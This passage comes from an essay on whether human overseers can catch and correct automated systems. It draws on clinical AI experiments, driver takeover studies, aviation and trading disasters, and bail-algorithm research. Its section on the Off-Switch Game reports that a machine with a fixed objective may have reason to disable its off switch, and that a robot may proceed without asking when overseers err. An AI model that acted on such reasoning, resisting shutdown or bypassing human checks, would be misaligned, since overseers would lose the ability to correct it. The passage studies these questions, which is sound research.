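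In the "highly sensitive" group, a typical physician would have treated 23 or 24 patients and seen about 16 of them recover. That number looks impressive without a comparison to untreated patients, and the group had only six or seven of those. By trusting the label and treating most of the group, physicians left themselves less evidence that the label was wrong. Vinas and colleagues call the result an illusion of causality, which is more likely when many patients recover without treatment.

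Physicians may also have had good reasons to defer to the label. They are trained to follow established classifications unless there is a strong reason not to, they knew nothing about the disease, which was invented, and nobody had told them whether the system was experimental. Vinas and colleagues accept that deference might be reasonable in such conditions, but reply that at least the ratings should have reflected the recoveries. I find this convincing for the second experiment, where the physicians had seen 60 outcomes and still believed that an ineffective drug worked. It is less clear that the error was due to AI, because no group received the same labels from a human source, and lay people had made the same error in earlier experiments that did not attribute the classification to an AI.

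In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also found no significant evidence that physicians with a favourable view of AI followed the labels more closely, although the researchers had expected this. A hospital might therefore gain little by choosing sceptics as overseers. It would probably do better to show overseers the recovery rates for treated and untreated patients side by side, so that they don't have to remember 60 cases.

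### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

Both medical experiments involved uncertain evidence. An older study at Volvo used an obvious obstacle. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers spent half an hour on a test track supervising a car that appeared to drive itself. The car ahead then swerved out of the lane and revealed either a balloon made to look like a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

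Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same drivers in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The researchers had warned the drivers beforehand that the automation might not cope with objects in the lane and that they could steer or brake at any time. The object first became visible about 11 seconds before the drivers would reach it, but the car in front then hid it, and it came back into full view only about three seconds before they would reach it. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the drivers who crashed, a third never put their hands on the wheel and about half never began to steer.

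Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers under this rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. Trust made a larger difference. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Of those who crashed, 95 per cent said they had expected the car to act. In Endsley's terms, they had perceived the object but wrongly projected what the car would do.

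The drivers answered these questions after the event, and a driver who has just hit a balloon may explain it by saying that they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. The drivers also knew that they were in an experiment, on a track with hardly any traffic. Even so, the study undermines a common way of checking on overseers. Cameras can show that a driver's eyes are on the road, and sensors can show that their hands are on the wheel, but neither can show that the driver understands the need to act.

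In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a newer study in a simulator, drivers also reacted to hazards later when they were supervising the automation than when they were driving themselves. (At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver has to watch it throughout.)

### Does it help to judge first?

The main evidence for making people think before they accept an answer comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The study analysed data from 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity of flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient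 with the most carbohydrates.

Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three obstacles cognitive forcing functions. The table shows the share of participants who correctly identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | AI's answer behind an obstacle |
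|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The obstacles recovered almost half of what people had lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. They did not significantly improve results across all meals, presumably because people also used the good suggestions somewhat less. A designer who cares most about rare, serious errors might accept that trade-off, but users might not, because they tended to like and trust the system less in the conditions where they caught more of its errors. People who enjoy mental effort also benefited more on average.

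In the heart-sound experiment, however, participants who judged before seeing the machine's answer did no better overall than those who saw it first. In the last block they did worse, getting 52 per cent right against 65 per cent. The researchers had predicted that judging first would help. With 24 people in each group, I would not conclude that judging first does harm, but the result does not support the idea that it protects patients.

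The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among their three obstacles, and their main result combines all three, so it is stronger evidence for slowing people down in some way than for having them judge first. However, they cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions if they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves.

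The errors also differed in kind. Someone who noticed rice in a picture of a meal could see that the AI had left rice off its list. The heart-sound system gave only a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal", so participants who disagreed with it had no reasoning to examine, and an obstacle that makes people study an explanation could hardly work.

The advertised accuracy may matter even more. Suppose that a doctor is right about 80 per cent of heart sounds and believes that the machine is right about 96 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, one of them must be right, and by the doctor's reckoning the probability that it is the machine is

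(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86.

The doctor should then defer to the machine every time. If the machine is in fact right only half the time, the same calculation gives 0.20, and the doctor should never defer. A doctor who judges first can see the disagreement clearly, but still doesn't know which of the two figures to use. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had an official figure of 96 per cent and no results to contradict it.

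No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations. A useful one would have doctors judge first with and without an explanation from the machine, and with an accuracy figure that the researchers update as the machine fails.

### What a hospital can detect and one doctor cannot

An updated figure has to come from somebody who sees many cases. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to provide it than a doctor with a patient waiting. They could use monitoring tools to track changes in how common a condition is and in which groups of patients a system handles. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, to distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs. For example, a developer might watch for a gradual change across many tasks and retrain the system. They also describe compliance oversight, in which a hospital's compliance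 officer, for instance, uses patient reports to demand retraining.

The advantage comes largely from the number of cases. If a doctor is again right about 80 per cent of heart sounds, and the machine's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's, the two will disagree on 26 per cent of recordings when the machine is 90 per cent reliable and on 44 per cent when its reliability drops to 60 per cent. In a block of ten, that means four or five disagreements instead of two or three. That difference could easily be chance, so it is not very surprising that most participants noticed nothing.

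Statisticians often use three standard deviations as the threshold for ruling out chance. For the rise in disagreements to reach it, the number of recordings must be at least

(3 × √(0.26 × 0.74) / 0.18)² ≈ 53.

A doctor who judges two recordings a day would need more than five weeks to notice that the machine is wrong, and would have to keep count, while a hospital that handles a hundred a day could notice by the evening. A more sensitive monitor would react sooner but raise more false alarms.

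The choice of what to count is just as important. A simple monitor that looked for sudden changes in how often the machine reported an abnormality would have missed the mistakes in the heart-sound experiment. The machine called six of the ten recordings abnormal in the first block, then seven, six and five. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, but half of the recordings were in fact abnormal, so the machine still reported the correct number of abnormalities.

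Disagreements would have exposed the fault, but only if the hospital recorded what the doctors thought before they saw the machine's answer. Doctors who see the recommendation first tend to move towards it, so they will agree with a failing machine more often than they would have on their own judgment. Having doctors judge first could therefore help the hospital even if it does nothing for the patient being assessed. The hospital would not have to ask for this in every case. If it had a hundred recordings a day and doctors judged a random tenth of them first, it would have its 53 comparisons within six days.

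## Can a person take over in time?

The third premise of the argument for a final human control is that an overseer who notices a machine's mistake can act before the mistake does harm. This depends on how long the person and the machine take to respond and how much time the situation allows. Researchers have measured human responses mostly in cars that steer and control their own speed. Pilots, missile crews and share traders have also had to take over from machines at short notice, and some failed even when they had minutes to act.

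### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway when it reaches roadworks where the lane markings disappear. Its driver is reading messages on a phone. The takeover has five steps:

1. The driver notices a warning sound.
2. The driver looks up and understands that the car has lost its lane and is heading for a barrier.
3. The driver chooses between braking and steering.
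4. The driver acts, which means putting down the phone, taking the wheel and moving a foot to the pedal.
5. The car responds to the brakes and slows down.

Some steps can overlap, since a driver may reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. Researchers usually define takeover time as the interval from the warning, or from the dangerous event if there is no warning, to the driver's first braking or steering, so it leaves out the fifth step. The time budget is the interval from the same starting point to the collision or other limit that the automation cannot handle.

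A person who has only been watching usually has the most catching up to do in the second step. Someone who has been driving for ten minutes already has situation awareness. They know that a van is coming up on the right, feel how the car grips the wet road, and expect the lane to narrow because they just passed the sign. A driver who was reading has to rebuild that awareness from a few glances, and one who was only watching may have seen the van without thinking about where it would be in five seconds.

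### How long drivers take

The largest pooled analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These studies gave 520 average takeover times for different experimental conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45.

Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, so Zhang and colleagues could estimate how much each circumstance adds to the takeover time.

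| Circumstance | Average increase |
|---|---|
| The warning is only visual, rather than a sound | 1.41 s |
| The time budget is long rather than short | 1.35 s |
| The driver is holding a device | 1.33 s |
| The driver's eyes were closed beforehand | 1.19 s |
| It is the driver's first takeover in the experiment, not the second | 1.00 s |
| There is no request to take over | 0.58 s |
| There is other traffic | 0.49 s |
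| The driver is doing a visual task with free hands | 0.29 s |

The estimates for visual warnings, closed eyes and traffic each rest on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

These increases do not simply add up. In a statistical model that considered several circumstances together, each one multiplied the takeover time. A driver in an urgent situation, looking at a mounted screen and alerted by a sound, took 2.15 seconds on average. Holding the device multiplied this by about 1.26, and having to allow for other road users multiplied it by about 1.20. Together they would bring it to

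2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.3 seconds.

Takeover time depends on how long drivers are given as well as on how quickly they can act. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats first. The longest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. A slow takeover can therefore be a sign of care, and drivers who take over quickly may brake or steer violently.

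The average of 2.72 seconds is probably too optimistic a guide to safety. The averages exclude participants who never responded, only five of the studies used a real car, and drivers in experiments often practised several times. Crashes also depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average one. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide what time budget is safe.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a newer review of 100 articles, repeats the figure of 2.72 seconds instead of calculating a new one. It adds that a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the rest. The studies it covers recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over. On average, they allow about 6 seconds more than a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But more time is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early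 request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a margin, though nobody has yet established how large the margin should be.

Some cars on the road give the driver almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations where they drifted out of their lane. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the shortest average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found, 0.69 seconds, would have been too long, so a driver of either car would have had to notice the drift without waiting for the request.

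### How far the car travels

At 30 metres a second, or 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 81 metres during a takeover of 2.7 seconds and 300 metres during one of 10 seconds. It then has to brake. If it slows by 7 metres a second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs another

30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres

to stop. The total is about 145 metres for the faster driver and 364 for the slower one.

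Now suppose that the car detects a stationary lorry 210 metres ahead and immediately asks the driver to take over. This is a time budget of 7 seconds, a common figure in experiments. A driver who brakes in a straight line cannot use all of it, because the last 64 metres are needed for stopping. Braking has to begin within

(210 − 64) / 30 ≈ 4.9 seconds.

An average driver manages this easily. But if takeover times had a mean of 2.7 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and a typical skew (a log-normal distribution), about 8 per cent of drivers would take longer than 4.9 seconds. Those drivers would hit the lorry unless they steered around it, even though the time budget was more than twice the average takeover time.

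### Touching the controls and driving well again

A driver who has taken the wheel may still steer badly for a while. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 experienced drivers in a motorway simulator. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Either way, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, long enough to travel more than a kilometre at 30 metres a second.

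After the first ten seconds or so, the drivers steered more steadily if the switch-off was predictable. This favours planned handovers, such as before a motorway exit, over sudden ones. The drivers had all used the same automation in two earlier studies, so inexperience with it is unlikely to explain the delay.

For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers, whose cars steered and controlled their own speed under the driver's supervision. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing) was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before.

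This doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. The driver takes over and immediately starts slowing the car by 2 metres a second every second, relative to the car ahead. This avoids a crash with 15 metres to spare. Yet the time to collision still falls for the first 1.1 seconds, to just under 3.9, because the gap initially shrinks by a larger percentage than the closing speed does. In Wang and Zhou's recordings of drivers who braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Much of that fall may simply come from the fifth step of a takeover, in which the driver has acted but the car has not yet slowed enough.

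The recordings show that danger often continues after the handover. When a takeover began with the car still closing in, the conflict took a median of about two seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter of these conflicts were unresolved after five seconds. Wang and Zhou therefore want collision-avoidance systems to keep checking whether the driver is braking hard enough.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. The captain had left for a rest, and two copilots were at the controls. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives the times from which this sequence is calculated:

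| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Ice crystals have probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnects. One copilot says "I have the controls" and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed display on the left is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning starts to sound and continues for 54 seconds |
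| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

A pilot had the controls almost immediately, which made this an excellent takeover by the usual measure. But the crew failed at the second step. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Lowering the nose corrects this, but the copilot mostly kept it raised.

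The BEA thinks the pilot may have feared the aircraft was flying too fast. He may also have distrusted the stall warning, which had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected, and a guidance display may have been directing him to raise the nose. Later the warning stopped because the speed readings had become invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When he lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

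At first, the pilot needed to make only gentle movements, mainly to keep the wings from tilting, because the flight controls tended to keep the aircraft level even without the autopilot. But within the first minute, the aircraft had left the conditions in which it could fly safely. BEA considers that by the time the captain was back and trying to make sense of the instruments, only a very determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered. More time would have helped only if the crew had used it to work out what was happening.

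Pilots had practised for unreliable speed readings, but in a simulator, where they more or less knew which failure to expect. They also had little experience of flying by hand at high altitude.

The automation handed over control because it had lost data it needed, and the crew lacked the same data. Igor Cherepinsky, who directed autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that when designers do not know how to do something, they hand control back to a human who may have no chance of success. Taking over without the necessary data is probably harder than most takeovers in driving experiments, where participants can usually see the obstacle and trust the speedometer.

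### The cut-out switch on the 737 MAX

The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had switches that could stop the automation. MCAS, the automatic flight-control system, moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The sensor was wrong on both flights. Two cut-out switches between the pilots disconnected the electric motor that moved the tail, and the pilots could then adjust the tail by turning a wheel by hand.

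Indonesia's transport safety committee reported in 2019 that a Lion Air crew had successfully used the cut-out switches on the evening before the first crash, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and had reached Jakarta. The next crew to fly the same aircraft, on 29 October 2018, never used them. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times with a switch on his control column while the first officer searched the handbook for a procedure. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The captain had noticed the nose going down and responded each time, but nobody had told the crew that MCAS existed, and they did not connect its movements with the cut-out switches.

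After that crash Boeing reminded pilots about the switches. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report (2019), the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, about three minutes before their aircraft crashed. By then MCAS had moved the tail a long way, and the engines were still at take-off power. The aircraft was flying so fast that the first officer could not move the tail with the wheel against the pressure of the air. The recorder later shows two short electric adjustments, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

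The cut-out switch stopped the tail from moving further but didn't reverse the movement MCAS had already made, so a delay mattered even if the pilots eventually chose the right switch. MCAS moved the tail at about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot who intervened after four seconds had to correct about 1.1 degrees, while one who took ten seconds had to correct the full 2.5.

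A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to MCAS within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The pilots on the accident flights also had to deal with conflicting speed readings and a control column that shook to warn of a stall. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to MCAS during those alarms.

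### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. Breaking Defense reports that the batteries were in automatic mode at the time of the first shootdown, meaning they would fire at apparent threats unless a person overrode them.

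The British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry (2004) describes the crew as launching the missile, so accounts differ on how much the machine did by itself. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

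Major General Michael Vane described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic." The crew had a minute, which is long compared with the takeovers in driving experiments, but they had to identify an object they could see only through the radar that had misidentified it. Waiting also carried a risk that a cautious driver does not face, because a crew that spent the minute checking might have died if the object had been a real missile.

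Much of Patriot's software came from an earlier programme for shooting down nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere, where almost everything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft. The crew's veto was supposed to make up for this distribution shift.

After the first shootdown, the army tried to give people firmer control. Crews left the computer in automatic mode so that it would keep tracking threats, but they put the launchers on standby. This was safe only as long as everyone understood that the standby setting was holding back the missiles. When a battery reported an incoming missile that did not exist, a commander ordered "bring your launchers to ready". He meant that crews should prepare to fire, but carrying out the order reconnected the launchers to the computer, which was still in automatic mode and fired at the F-18.

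### Faster than any person

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its share orders to stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, described the failure in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new software on its servers but missed one of the eight. That server still had an old, unused function, and the new software reused the signal that had once activated it. When the market opened, the server began sending orders without tracking that it had already filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. The firm lost over $460 million.

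Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second on average, too many for anyone to review one by one. Each minute the staff spent on diagnosis cost about $10 million, though Knight learned the final loss only after disposing of the shares. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

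Knight's staff had 45 minutes, far longer than any driver has, but they tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old function on those servers as well and made the problem worse. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident. Knight would have done better to disconnect the system from the market first and look for the cause afterwards, since a halt would have cost little compared with the $10 million a minute it was losing.

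### Limits that people set beforehand

If a machine acts faster than people can respond, people can decide in advance when it must stop and have another mechanism enforce that limit. This is an example of what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. A broker's software can check each order before it leaves the firm and block it if it is too large or would take the firm's total holdings above a fixed amount. The Commission already required brokers to have such controls when Knight's software failed.

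Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing automatically blocked orders when the account exceeded it. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate these positions grew, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. An automatic block would have prevented almost all of the loss without anyone having to understand the fault.

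Stock exchanges apply similar limits to the whole market. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. These two halts do not apply late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The halts are automatic, so they take effect faster than a person could act, and they give people time to check prices, find faults and decide what to do.

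Such a limit has the same disadvantage as an interlock, in that it is itself a narrow rule. A 7 per cent fall triggers the same halt whether the cause is a software fault or news of a war, although stopping trading may help in the first case and only delay the fall in the second. The limit also does not prevent harm that it does not measure. A program could make thousands of small bad trades without exceeding a limit on order size.

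People may also change their behaviour because they know the limit. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days. Investors who saw prices approaching the limit had a reason to sell before trading stopped, and their selling pushed prices down further. The regulator suspended the rule within the week and acknowledged this effect.

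Setting a price cap means deciding in advance which mistakes to accept. During the Sydney siege, a cap of twice the normal fare would have limited Uber's prices from the start, before anyone at the company had heard about the gunman. The same cap would also have applied after every rock concert, when a higher fare might have brought in more drivers and done no harm.

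## When does a human override improve the decision?

The main attraction of letting a person make the final decision in each case is that they can distinguish situations that a fixed rule treats the same. For example, a price cap applies equally during a siege and a rock concert, but a person can tell the two apart. However, people also mistake ordinary cases for special ones and replace a good decision with a worse one.

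### The broken leg

In Paul Meehl's broken-leg example from the 1950s, a formula uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to calculate a 90 per cent probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. The family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, so any sensible person would override the formula.

New information justifies overriding a formula only if it changes which decision is best. If a formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to see a film, and he breaks his leg that day, a person is right to override the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula's builders to have had much data on them, a doctor can hardly be mistaken about one, and very few people go out to see a film on the day they break a leg. Most new facts are weaker. If the professor had only caught a cold, the probability might have dropped from 90 to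 70 per cent, and the best prediction would still have been that he would go.

Meehl thought that formulas usually predicted at least as well as experts, and he did not tell the story to defend intuition. In later comparisons in mental health care, formulas have had a modest advantage on average. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions.

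People can easily override a formula for a weak reason, because almost every case has something unusual about it and a plausible story can make a weak fact seem decisive. The formula may also already include the fact. If a risk score includes a defendant's earlier arrests, a judge who is stricter because of those arrests may be counting them twice.

Suppose that, out of a hundred cases, one contains a real broken leg and twenty others contain something that resembles one. The formula is wrong about the real one and about four of the other twenty. Someone who reverses its prediction in all 21 cases corrects those five errors but makes 16 new ones.

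A doctor has good reason to override a formula only when they know something about the patient that makes its answer unlikely to hold. Doctors often argue that a formula describes populations and cannot settle what is wrong with one patient, a gap that Toma and Yusupov say clinical judgement must bridge. They are right that a model can fail on rare and atypical patients. But the doctor is uncertain about the individual too, and the formula's uncertainty doesn't justify preferring a less certain guess.

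### How many good actions can an overseer afford to block?

Suppose a machine proposes an action that is bad with probability *p*. A bad action costs *L*, and a good one is worth *G*. An overseer blocks a share *d* of the bad actions and a share *f* of the good ones, and a blocked action is worth nothing. Without the overseer, the average action is worth

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*.

The overseer saves *p* × *d* × *L* by blocking bad actions and loses (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G* by blocking good ones. Oversight therefore helps only if

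*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*.

In this example, one in ten of a machine's actions is bad, with *L* = 50 and *G* = 10. Without an overseer, the average action is worth 9 − 5 = 4. The table shows what happens when an overseer catches half of the bad actions but also blocks some of the good ones.

| Share of good actions blocked | Bad actions blocked per 1,000 | Good actions blocked per 1,000 | Average value of an action |
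|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 6.05 |
| 28% (break-even) | 50 | 250 | 4.00 |
| 40% | 50 | 360 | 2.90 |

At the break-even point, the overseer blocks five good actions for every bad one. An overseer can therefore be wrong in most overrides and still be useful, as long as allowing a bad action is much worse than blocking a good one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as in the cinema example, more than half of the overrides have to be right.

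As a system makes fewer mistakes, its overseer must be better at telling good actions from bad ones to improve its decisions. If the developer reduces the share of bad actions from one in ten to one in a hundred, an unchecked action is worth 9.4 on average. The overseer who still blocks half of the bad actions and 5 per cent of the good ones now lowers that value to about 9.2, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good actions to block by mistake. To be useful, this overseer would have to block less than about 2.5 per cent of the good actions.

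The calculation leaves out the overseer's wages and any delay. It also assumes that blocking an action does no harm in itself. That is true when a radiologist dismisses a false alarm, but an overseer who substitutes another action can cause a loss that the machine would have avoided, as people did in the 2002 mid-air collision over southern Germany and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

### The off-switch game

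Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a similar trade-off from the machine's side. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Its objective is to benefit the person, but its estimate of the action's value to them, *U*, is uncertain. Switching off has a value of zero.

Without asking, the robot can get the average value of *U* by acting or zero by switching itself off. If it waits, a person who always chooses correctly lets it act when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative. The robot's expected gain from waiting is therefore

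E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. This gain is never negative. With the earlier numbers, acting at once is worth 4, while waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, a gain of 5.

The robot gains by waiting for the person's decision only because it is unsure whether its action is good. A machine that takes a fixed objective for granted may have a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot may need an off switch even if it knows exactly what the person values, because the person may know a crucial fact that the robot lacks. The broken leg in Meehl's example is a fact of this kind.

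Human error weakens the argument. If the person catches a share *d* of the bad actions and wrongly halts a share *f* of the good ones, the gain from waiting instead of acting is

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*,

which is the override condition again. With the person in the table's last row, the robot loses 1.1 by waiting. A robot that cared only about that person's interests would then go ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

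They also work out the case in which the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The gain from waiting is then

*σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × P(*C*).

Here P(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and *π*′ measures how steeply the person's willingness to let the robot act rises with the value of the action. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain and when the person's choices depend more closely on that value. If the person pressed the switch at random, *π*′ would be zero and waiting could only lose value.

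They quantify human error by assuming that people err mainly in unimportant decisions. This is optimistic, because overseers can also miss serious errors, as the doctors in the heart-sound experiment did. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and human errors. In that solution, the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

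Fracture software is passive, so its designers make the choice that the robot makes in this game, by deciding which of the software's outputs need a doctor's consent. They could require consent for every output, but this has a drawback too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

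### Are two heads better than one?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared a person using an AI system with the person alone and the system alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are close to a test of override.

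They measured each difference in standard deviations. On average, people with a machine did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. This average hides a split:

- Where people were better than the machine, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people alone.
- Where the machine was better than people, the combination fell short of the machine by 0.54.

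One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The last column shows how often someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the machine would be right, assuming that human and machine errors are unrelated.

| Task | Machine alone | People alone | People with the machine | Perfect choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
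| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The hotel task offered more to gain, but people reduced accuracy by overruling the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This is a problem for human override as a safeguard, because organisations tend to adopt a system when it does the task better than their staff.

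Doctors will probably do better with software than without it, so a hospital can benefit from the software even if it is not allowed to let it decide alone. People judging a hotel review or a photograph, like participants in the experiments on algorithm aversion, have little chance to learn a decisive fact that the machine lacks, so results from these tasks may understate what overseers can contribute.

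An update suggests that combining people with newer AI still gives worse results than using the better of the two alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors by the agents may have affected the figures.

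People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, but this comparison can't show that dividing the task caused the improvement. The earlier analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to determine whether dividing the task helps.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail hearings offer a test with real consequences. In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, judges decide which defendants go free until trial. By law, they may consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a new crime. A simple algorithm scores these risks from 1 to 6, using facts such as age and earlier convictions, and recommends release or detention. Judges can overrule it, and they have information it does not use, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charges.

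A strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one because fewer defendants are free. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 defendants out of 100, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 70 with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

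The judge had detained some of those 70, so nobody could observe what those defendants would have done if released. But because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

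The more successful judges had about the same years of experience and political affiliations as the rest, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more successful judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

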